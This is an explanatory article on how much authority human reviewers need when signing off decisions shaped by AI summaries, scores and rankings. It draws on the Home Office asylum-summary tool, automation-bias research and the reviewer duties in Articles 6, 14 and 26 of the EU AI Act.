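# Human sign-off on AI-shaped decisions: how much authority the reviewer needs

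## What it means to sign off a decision that AI has shaped

Many organisations now make *AI-shaped decisions*, in which an AI system selects files, scores or ranks the people in them, summarises evidence or drafts the reasons before a person signs. The *reviewer* is the person who examines the case and the AI output before the decision takes effect. The *sign-off* is the recorded act by which the reviewer makes the decision the organisation's own. Governments and companies usually present the sign-off as a protection for the people affected by the decision.

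In a hypothetical case, a caseworker opens an asylum applicant's file. Her screen shows a one-page summary of his interview, which a language model wrote, and a risk score near the top of the scale. The fifty-page transcript is one click away. She reads the summary, glances at the score, sees nothing odd and signs a refusal.

In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. A spot check found decisions of similar quality in both groups, and none of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had swayed them. But technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that contained errors or gaps, so the pilot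 did not test how caseworkers would handle flawed summaries.

The tool went into operation in April 2026. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that the tool cannot decide a claim and that decision-makers must read all the evidence. The campaigners behind Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives a result for the ministry's checks: 45 failures in 203 summaries, or 22%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so that figure and the pilot's 9% may rest on different standards. Either way, the person who signs is now the main filter. (Risk scores have a history at the ministry too. It scrapped a tool that scored visa applicants in 2020, after a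 legal challenge, as Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* recalls.)

### Presence, power, ability to tell, answerability

Officials tend to describe the caseworker's role as "human in the loop". Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that the label covers both someone who can override a tool and someone who can only observe and report. The label conflates four different things.

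The caseworker was *present*, in that the refusal could not go out without her. She had *formal power* if the rules let her *override* the AI output, which means making a different decision. She was *able to tell* if she had the evidence, knowledge and time to discover that the summary was wrong. She is *answerable* because her name is on the letter and someone can ask her to justify the refusal.

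A person can have any one of these without the others. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes cases where this happened. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

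Authority is also of little use to a reviewer who cannot see the mistake. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical member of staff who gets an AI summary of a student's message and can approve, edit or refer it, but cannot see why the system chose its category or what it left out. The Home Office pilot was fairly similar. Its designers deliberately simplified the summaries by leaving out references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

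This is why the two sides in public arguments about these tools often address different questions. Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* covers another Home Office system, which recommends actions in immigration cases. Critics feared that caseworkers would approve its recommendations without assessing them. The government answered that a human official reviews each one, but the critics had not disputed that an official was involved.

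Answerability is the easiest of the four to create, since it takes only a signature field, but on its own it can do harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. They ask separately whether the overseer gets, notices and correctly interprets the relevant information, and whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act on it. A reviewer's *authority level* is what she may do without asking permission, which can range from returning a case for correction to suspending the system.

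### Three arrangements

The caseworker must approve each case before a decision goes out. In other arrangements, a person monitors a running system and can step in, or reviews decisions after they have taken effect. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If approval is required, no decision goes out. Under monitoring, the system's decision goes out unchanged, and with later review, the applicant has already received it.

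Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from monitoring by the person's causal role. Someone who must approve is a gate, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. Someone who monitors is a switch, because the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override one. The two may look almost identical on a screen, but with a gate the system acts only once a person agrees, while with a switch it acts unless a person objects within a set time. Later review, such as a weekly audit, mostly corrects the system's future behaviour rather than the decision under review. But if an organisation holds back a week's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, that person can still stop each of them, and Baum and Laux treat this as monitoring with a delay.

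They also conclude, contrary to much official practice, that compulsory approval does not by itself amount to oversight. A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, works as a component of the process. A well-prepared monitor with real means to intervene may protect people better, though this is a conceptual claim, not an empirical finding. Compulsory approval still has the advantage that a person sees every refusal before it does harm. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search, where officers may release a suspect after a human assessment, but by then the harm has already happened.

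Still, Baum and Laux identify a conflict in the caseworker's job. She has to keep cases moving, but she is also supposed to notice when the tool that helps her do so goes wrong. If an organisation cannot avoid this double role, they suggest that it have someone independent of the front line look at patterns across cases.

### Automation bias, rubber-stamping and fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Skitka splits it into two errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. If the man's risk score is wrong and the caseworker refuses him because of it, she makes a commission error. If he described his detention on page 31 of the transcript,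 but the summary leaves it out and she never checks the transcript, she makes an omission error. Summaries make omission errors easy to commit because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing.

Omission errors involve more than ordinary inattention. In a flight simulation, Skitka's participants missed an average of 2.44 of six critical events with an imperfect aid and 0.18 with no aid, although the aid improved their performance overall. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names.

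*Rubber-stamping* is approving an output without an examination that could have changed the result. Automation bias can cause it, but so can workload, targets and lack of power. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to override a wrong notice, at least in theory, but performance targets favoured volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Someone working under such targets may thoroughly distrust the system and still sign. Conversely, the caseworker could show automation bias without rubber-stamping if she spent an hour on the file in good faith but the score influenced how she read every page.

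*Fatigue* is a separate problem. Long hours, high volume or distressing material weaken a reviewer's attention and judgement, even on files that no AI system has touched. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has separate items for training about automation bias, for authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and for measures against fatigue: a maximum workload per shift, "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions, and rotation between tasks so that operators do not go numb to them. Keeping these items separate is sensible, because a rested caseworker may still lack permission to disagree, and one who has permission may still not know what the summary left out.

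In practice the causes mix. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, a close relative of automation bias, sets in when several tasks compete for a person's attention, so an overloaded reviewer may well become more credulous. An observer also cannot tell the cause from the outcome. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendations. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may be, but officers would also agree with the tool frequently if it were usually right, or if they expected trouble for departing from it.

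### The work that automation leaves to people

The problem is older than current AI. Writing about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and the job of monitoring the automatic system. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Managers can make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and a reviewer can likewise sign a decision without examining it.

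Bainbridge's other objection is that the operator may lack the knowledge to check the system. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot redo the computation in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what she should judge them by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". People also lose knowledge and skills they seldom use, so the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

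Not all of this applies to the caseworker. She reads varied files rather than watching a dial that hardly moves, and she doesn't have to respond within seconds to prevent a plant failure. Faulty summaries are also not rare, judging by the failure rates in the Home Office's own checks. A better tool would make them rare, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance would then apply more strongly.

How far the objection about knowledge applies depends on what the caseworker is reviewing. She can check the summary against the transcript, though a full comparison uses up the time the tool saves. She has nothing comparable for a score that a model has computed from thousands of past cases, and can only judge whether the number seems plausible. She may therefore be a competent reviewer of the summary but close to useless as a check on the score.

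Much of this is outside the reviewer's control. The EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain AI systems, divides the duties between two kinds of organisation. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, as an employer does with a recruitment tool it has bought. A *high-risk AI system* is one that the Act regulates strictly because of its purpose, such as selecting job applicants.

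Either organisation can put a name under every decision, but that name helps the man whose claim the caseworker refused only if she could have found the error and changed the letter. What must a reviewer be able to do, and under what conditions, for the signature to protect anyone?

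## Finding where AI shaped the decision and grading what is at stake

How much authority a reviewer needs depends on what an AI system did to the file and how much harm a mistake would do. An organisation has to find out both before it decides which powers to give its reviewers.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, recommends starting with an inventory of the AI systems a company develops or buys. An inventory is useful, but it can miss the AI that shaped a particular decision. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa football club to give no tickets to away fans for its match against Maccabi Tel Aviv, as West Midlands Police had recommended. After public criticism, the force wrote a report so that the group could reconsider. The report cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took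 place.

The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee traced the false match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary. That error came too late to affect the group's first decision. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), quoted by the radio station This is The Coast, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee report seeing confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. According to that evidence, senior officers later repeated the claims, including in the group's meetings.

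An inventory might have listed Copilot as office software, but it would not have shown that a Copilot answer had become part of the case for excluding the fans.

### Tracing backwards from the signature

It is safer to start from a decision that somebody has signed and work backwards:

1. Lay out everything the signer had in front of her, including scores, colours and the order of any list.
2. For each item, find out who or what produced it, and from which material.
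3. Repeat this for that material until the trail reaches something no AI system has touched, such as the application as the applicant sent it.
4. Look for cases that entered the process alongside this one and never reached a signer.

Wherever AI was used on the material, the organisation should record which system it was, its input and output, who set the instructions or cut-offs, and where the original is. Without the original, nobody can check the output against its source. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had told West Midlands Police about the Amsterdam match, partly because nobody recorded the meeting and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. No AI was involved in that step, but an organisation loses the same kind of evidence when it keeps an AI summary and deletes the recording.

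In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 2,400 job applications a month. An AI system scores each one and colours 400 green, 800 amber and 1,200 red. A recruiter signs the invitations and the rejections.

In many offices, a draft is the last thing produced before someone signs the decision. If an AI system wrote the reasons for a refusal, the reviewer does not see the case for the opposite outcome, because a draft refusal contains only reasons to refuse. She also cannot tell whether anyone weighed the evidence before the system wrote them. A record of whether the caseworker decided before or after the AI wrote the draft is therefore useful, because a caseworker who only asks a model to tidy her prose has already made the judgment herself, while one who receives a finished refusal has to find a reason to object to it.

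The draft may be based on a model's summary, and the reviewer cannot tell from the summary which facts the model left out. In the Home Office pilot of asylum interview summaries, only 42% of the 26 users who answered a survey thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The percentages are rough because so few people answered, but these users had doubts even though they had seen only summaries that passed the specialists' check.

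The interview record may itself be AI output. Many British social workers use tools that transcribe their conversations and write them up. The charity CARE (2026) reports research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found such tools in use at 85 local authorities, and mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). That sample can show that such errors happen, but not how often. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Institute, Parker (2026) thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. The social worker who was in the room is the best person to review it, while she still remembers the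 conversation. A colleague who opens the file a year later sees an ordinary case note and cannot know what the client said.

With a score, the reviewer cannot see which facts produced the number, how much each one counted, or how close the case came to a cut-off. If the recruiter sees only colours, an applicant one point short of amber looks exactly like the applicant at the very bottom. (A score can even count as the decision itself under EU data protection law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.)

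A ranking adds the problem of people whose files nobody opens. A recruiter with twenty interview slots and 2,400 ranked names has little reason to read past the first hundred or so. She could open the other applications, but in practice she never will. She also cannot tell from the order alone whether the twentieth and twenty-first applicants were far apart or practically equal.

Filtering is the hardest to notice, because the reviewer does not see the people it removes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe background-check tools for high-volume hiring, where an employer may exclude applicants flagged "high risk" before a caseworker reviews their files. Filtering can also start earlier. If an AI system chooses who sees a job advertisement, some suitable people never learn of the vacancy, and if it writes the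 required qualifications, others read them and do not apply. Tracing signed decisions will not find any of these people, so the search for missing cases has to be a separate step.

### What the Commission counts as high-risk

For organisations in the EU, the trace also helps to determine whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. If it is, its provider and deployer will have strict duties from December 2027. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it interprets Article 6, which sets the test. The consultation closed in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog, the Commission has promised one by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret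 the Act authoritatively.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A system's classification depends on whether the provider intends it for a listed use. The European Commission concludes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a person at the end of the process does not change what the system is for. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a compulsory approval step.

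One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the hiring example. A tool compares CVs with job descriptions and sorts candidates into groups such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters may review and override the results, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. It is enough that the tool "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for instance by putting some applications first, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job.

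A provider can take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class if the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. The rationale for all four is that such a system normally does not materially influence the outcome, meaning that it does not affect the substance of the decision. The European Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly and gives examples of systems that meet them and systems that do not.

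| Condition in Article 6(3) | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring them |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
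| It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending an outcome for that claim |

The same product can be exempt or high-risk depending on what it does. The Commission would exempt a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter, but if the tool chooses the necessary qualifications itself, it is high-risk. Likewise, a visa office's system is exempt if it only sorts documents into fixed folders, but not if it also hides some of them or suggests how credible the applicant is. The person doing the trace therefore has to look at what the system does to the file, since a product name such as "document organiser"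 is a poor guide to that.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. *Profiling* is a term from data protection law for automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. The rule fits the rationale of the exceptions, because they cover tasks that leave the judgement to someone else, and profiling is itself a judgement about a person. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, provided nobody draws conclusions about them from it. A suitability score computed from a CV plainly is profiling, so the provider in the hiring example cannot use any of the exceptions.

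A tool can also lose the exception by profiling an employer's own staff. The Commission describes a system that looks for departures from earlier recruitment decisions, which could normally qualify as pattern detection. But this system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews, which is profiling, so the exception does not apply.

Splitting a system into parts does not by itself secure an exemption either. Suppose one module extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results. A provider might call the first module procedural and the third clerical. The European Commission would assess all three together if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it applies the same reasoning to AI agents that act in linked steps. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely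 separable and does not contribute to that influence. This is a good reason to trace the whole chain, including the steps that seem routine.

The provider makes the assessment itself. If it relies on an exception, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages deployers to check before they buy. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that this happens when an organisation builds an agent to sift CVs or uses a general-purpose AI tool for another high-risk purpose.

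### Grading the stakes

High-risk status is a yes-or-no label, so an employer cannot use it to judge how bad a particular mistake would be. The label also depends mainly on what the provider intended the system for, but a general search tool can corrupt a serious decision that nobody intended it for, as happened in Birmingham. The organisation therefore needs its own grading, and five factors cover most of what matters.

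*Severity* is what the person loses if the decision is wrong. For an asylum applicant, that may be safety. The European Commission treats recruitment as serious because it is the main way into the labour market and affects people's livelihoods, but leaves out everyday management decisions such as who gets which office space.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can correct the mistake, and how soon. A missing document usually causes a delay of a few days. But someone who wrongly loses a job to another applicant usually can't get it back, even if the employer later admits the error. Canada's federal government considers reversibility when setting the impact levels for its automated decisions.

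The *number of people* should include everyone whose case passes through the same step, and not just the person named in the file.

*Ease of challenge* depends on what the person knows. To contest an AI-shaped decision effectively, she has to know that a decision was made, that AI played a part and what the output was, and she needs somebody with the power to reconsider. A legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools, reported by the immigration law site EIN, found that the ministry does not share the tools' output with applicants. The lawyers also understood that it does not tell applicants it uses AI. An applicant can therefore contest the refusal letter but not the AI summary behind it. Most rejected job applicants know even less, because they never receive reasons.

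The last factor is *how much of the record AI produced*. If an AI system scores an application that the applicant wrote, the reviewer can check the score against the application. But suppose one system transcribes an interview, a second summarises the transcript, a third scores the summary and a fourth drafts the letter. The summary, score and letter will probably agree, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because an error in the transcript would carry through to all three. If the organisation has deleted the recording, even a diligent reviewer with plenty of time has nothing independent to check them against.

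An organisation should let the worst of these factors set the grade, rather than average them, and record why, so that a later reader can disagree with the reason. An irreversible harm is still serious when it affects few people, and an appeal is of little use to someone who cannot find out what to appeal against. Grading this way will put some ordinary decisions in a high grade, which takes more reviewer time. The organisation can lower a grade by changing the process, for example by keeping recordings or letting applicants see and correct the summary.

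### One fault, repeated in every case

The grading so far applies to any decision, with or without AI. An AI system raises the stakes because a single fault in it affects every case with the same feature.

In the hiring example, suppose that 5% of the 1,200 red applicants each month, or 60 people, are suitable for the job. Each rejection looks minor because the person misses one interview and applies elsewhere, but a single setting in one system would affect 720 people a year.

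Recruiters who read the applications without any score would also reject suitable people, perhaps more than 60 a month, but their mistakes would vary. One recruiter might distrust career breaks while a colleague does not mind them, so an applicant who took time out to care for a parent has a fair chance of reaching the colleague. If the AI system scores career breaks as missing experience, such applicants lose points whichever recruiter is on duty. They may also lose points at every other employer that uses the same system, so applying elsewhere may not help them much.

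A repeated fault may also fall mostly on one group, such as women or people with disabilities, and no one can see this from a single file. Open Rights Group makes this point about the asylum summaries. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how the faults in its pilot were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. A 9% failure rate could be spread evenly, or it could be 3% for most applicants and 40% for speakers of one language, which would be a different problem.

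Employers are also much more likely to notice when the system marks an unsuitable applicant green than when it marks a suitable one red. Somebody finds out at the interview that a green applicant is unsuitable, but a suitable applicant marked red is rejected, and the employer never learns what it missed. Occasional checks may not help much. If 5% of red applicants are suitable, as assumed, a recruiter who opens ten red applications at random has about a 60% chance of finding nobody suitable, and could reasonably conclude that the score works well.

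The employer should therefore grade the decision twice, once for the single applicant and once for everyone the same fault would affect. The grade may be modest for one job rejection, but it is high for a year of them, because many people are affected and no applicant can see the pattern. The remedies also differ. A recruiter who finds one suitable person among the reds can invite that person to an interview. To help the other 59 assumed to be among that month's reds, somebody has to read the rest of the red applications or correct the score.

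## What the EU AI Act requires of reviewers and their employers

In the hiring example, somebody has to read the rest of the red applications or correct the score. The EU AI Act makes the provider and the employer share responsibility for making that possible. Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system that people can oversee, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the employer, to choose and equip those people.

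Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both without changing their wording. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14* as of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the unchanged wording of Article 26(2) from the consolidated text of that date.

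### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively". The duty concerns the product, so a provider could in principle meet it even if a customer assigns no one to oversee the system.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore can't excuse a badly tested score by saying that a recruiter will look at it. The paragraph also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The manual may tell recruiters to read every application, but at 2,400 a month (the figure assumed in the example), the provider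 can foresee that some recruiters will reject applications rated red without reading them, and another instruction in the manual would do little to prevent this.

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. These factors can require different levels of oversight. A tool that only ranks applicants has little formal autonomy, yet its ranking may determine most outcomes, so a provider that considered only autonomy would choose measures that are too weak.

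The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a hiring tool might hide its colour rating until the recruiter has recorded her own view, and the employer might read a random sample of red-rated applications each month. On its face, the paragraph lets a provider leave nearly all the measures to its customers, although the provider would still have to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

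### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not prescribe how to prove that they can. For a recruiter, an employer might look for evidence of this kind:

| Ability | Signs that she has it | Signs that she lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it | She can name the kinds of application it scores badly, and in a drill she notices a batch of garbled scores | She knows one overall accuracy figure, and a week of odd scores passes without a report |
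| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She can explain how the colour might sway her, and the screen or routine reminds her while she works | She saw one slide about it when she joined |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows what the score measures and how far an applicant is from the cut-off | Two recruiters give different accounts of what the same score means |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can invite a red applicant today, and earlier overrides took effect | She needs a manager's approval, or the rejection goes out before she can act |
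| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | Staff have stopped it in a drill and know what happens to waiting applications | Only the vendor's helpdesk can stop it, and nobody has ever asked |

The recruiter cannot understand the system better than its provider does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for providers of hiring tools. They focus on tools that rely on another company's language model. The provider of such a tool may not get the technical information it needs from that company, and then it cannot tell employers about the model's limitations. That company may also change the model later. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask how the provider reassesses oversight whenever the model, the data or the screen changes.

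Another of their questions is about applicants the recruiter never sees. They suggest that providers describe the parts of the screen that alert users to hidden information, such as when a list of candidates has been shortened. The recruiter would know from a line such as "1,200 applicants not shown" that these people exist, but not whether the system was wrong about any of them.

Interpreting a suitability score correctly includes knowing that 60 out of 100 does not mean a 60% chance that the applicant will do the job well, unless the provider has tested and adjusted the scores to mean that. Recruiters will probably assume it does if nobody tells them otherwise.

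The fourth ability includes disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A recruiter disregards a score when she judges the application without it, though she may still reach the same result. She overrides it when she invites someone the system marked red. Reversing an output is often the hardest because she has to undo something that has already happened. If the software sends rejections overnight, she can only email an applicant the next morning to retract the rejection, and by then the interview slots may be full.

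Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a factory machine, that often means standing still. A hiring tool that stops scoring but keeps sending the rejections in its queue has not reached a safe state in any useful sense. The provider has to decide what happens to that queue, and the employer has to decide who reads the applications while the tool is stopped. If the employer doesn't have the staff to read the assumed 2,400 a month, it can't stop the tool without leaving applications unread.

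Punzi and colleagues want providers to show which tests, drills or usability studies demonstrate that overseers can detect anomalies and stop the system. They also ask what limits on workload or queues would guarantee that people can intervene in time. An authority might accept less than the researchers ask for, but this information would still be better evidence than a screenshot showing that an override button exists.

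### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests *independent review*, in which no reviewer sees another's conclusion before reaching their own. If the second person merely countersigns the first person's finding, perhaps only one person has examined the match.

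The rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake would do the most harm. The exception is not limited to urgent cases, though lawmakers may have had urgent searches in mind.

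The exception removes only the two-person check, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's online copy of *Article 26*, which covers deployers' duties, also limits police who use a system to identify people after the event, for example from recorded footage. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of the system's output.

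### What the employer has to add

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the reviewer's employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but Article 26(3) lets it decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

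The employer must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months, so the reviewer can look back at earlier scores. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, which removes one obstacle to challenging a decision.

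Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch in how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias and many of its causes arise in the deployer's workplace. These causes include workload, tiredness, the complexity of the task and the social environment. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but has no control over whether a manager expects a recruiter to review 120 applications in a morning.

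Article 26(2) may close part of this gap, because "necessary support" can reasonably include enough time. But the Act doesn't confirm that reading, and it defines neither "support" nor "authority". The Omnibus has weakened the more general duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. According to the European Union's explanation of the change, they now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Article 26(2) still requires employers to ensure that reviewers of high-risk systems have the necessary training.

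### What "authority" can mean

At a minimum, the recruiter needs authority over the individual case, meaning that she may invite a red applicant without asking anybody. Article 14(4)(d) would make little sense otherwise, because the provider's override button is useless to someone whose employer forbids her to press it.

Article 14(4)(e) also requires the provider to enable people to stop the system, which implies that someone on the employer's side is allowed to do so. That person need not be the recruiter. The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and employers are free to organise the work, so an employer could probably let recruiters override single scores and give a manager the power to halt the tool. The duty to suspend a risky system likewise falls on the employer as an organisation. But the recruiter is likely to be the first to notice a problem, and the manager won't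 know to stop the tool unless the recruiter reports it.

Reviewers may also have formal permission to override a system but be afraid to use it, as in the Polish job centres where some managers discouraged overrides. An adviser in that position has "authority" under Article 26(2) if the word refers only to the written rules, but may not if it also covers the adviser's real position in the office. The broader reading seems better, because Article 14 is about effective oversight, and oversight is not effective when managers punish people for using their permission to override. No court has decided this, as the duty does not apply yet.

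Employers tend to offer weak evidence of a reviewer's authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart shows whom the recruiter reports to, but not whether she can move an applicant from red to the interview list or what happened the last time she tried. A written mandate, matching permissions in the software and a record of overrides that took effect would be much more convincing.

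The Omnibus gives the Commission a chance to clear this up. Article 96 now provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so the guidelines should cover both the provider's design duty and the employer's choice of reviewers.

### Dates and fines

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley says the EU postponed the Annex III date mainly because technical standards were late, and companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

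Some older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and, as long as the design stays the same, perhaps never have any duty to its reviewers under Article 26(2). According to Cooley, the exemption applies by type and model, so one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same design. It is hard to predict how long the exemption will last for software that vendors update every few weeks, since the amended paragraph does not specify which changes are significant.

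Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act sets that deadline in its paragraph on older systems, so a new benefits tool that reaches the market in 2028 should have to comply immediately. Cooley, however, lists 2030 as the general deadline for the public sector.

Under Article 99(4) of the Act, a provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. National authorities can also issue warnings and take other non-monetary measures, and each country decides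 how far it fines its own public bodies.

The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an AI system, instead of a national authority, if the system's provider or another company in the same group also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can impose the same fines as a national authority, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to comply. An employer that buys such a system from an unrelated company remains under national supervision.

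### The draft standard on human oversight

A provider that wants to know what "effectively" means in practice will probably look to a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act appeared this autumn. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it concerns quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption that a provider meets the oversight requirements.

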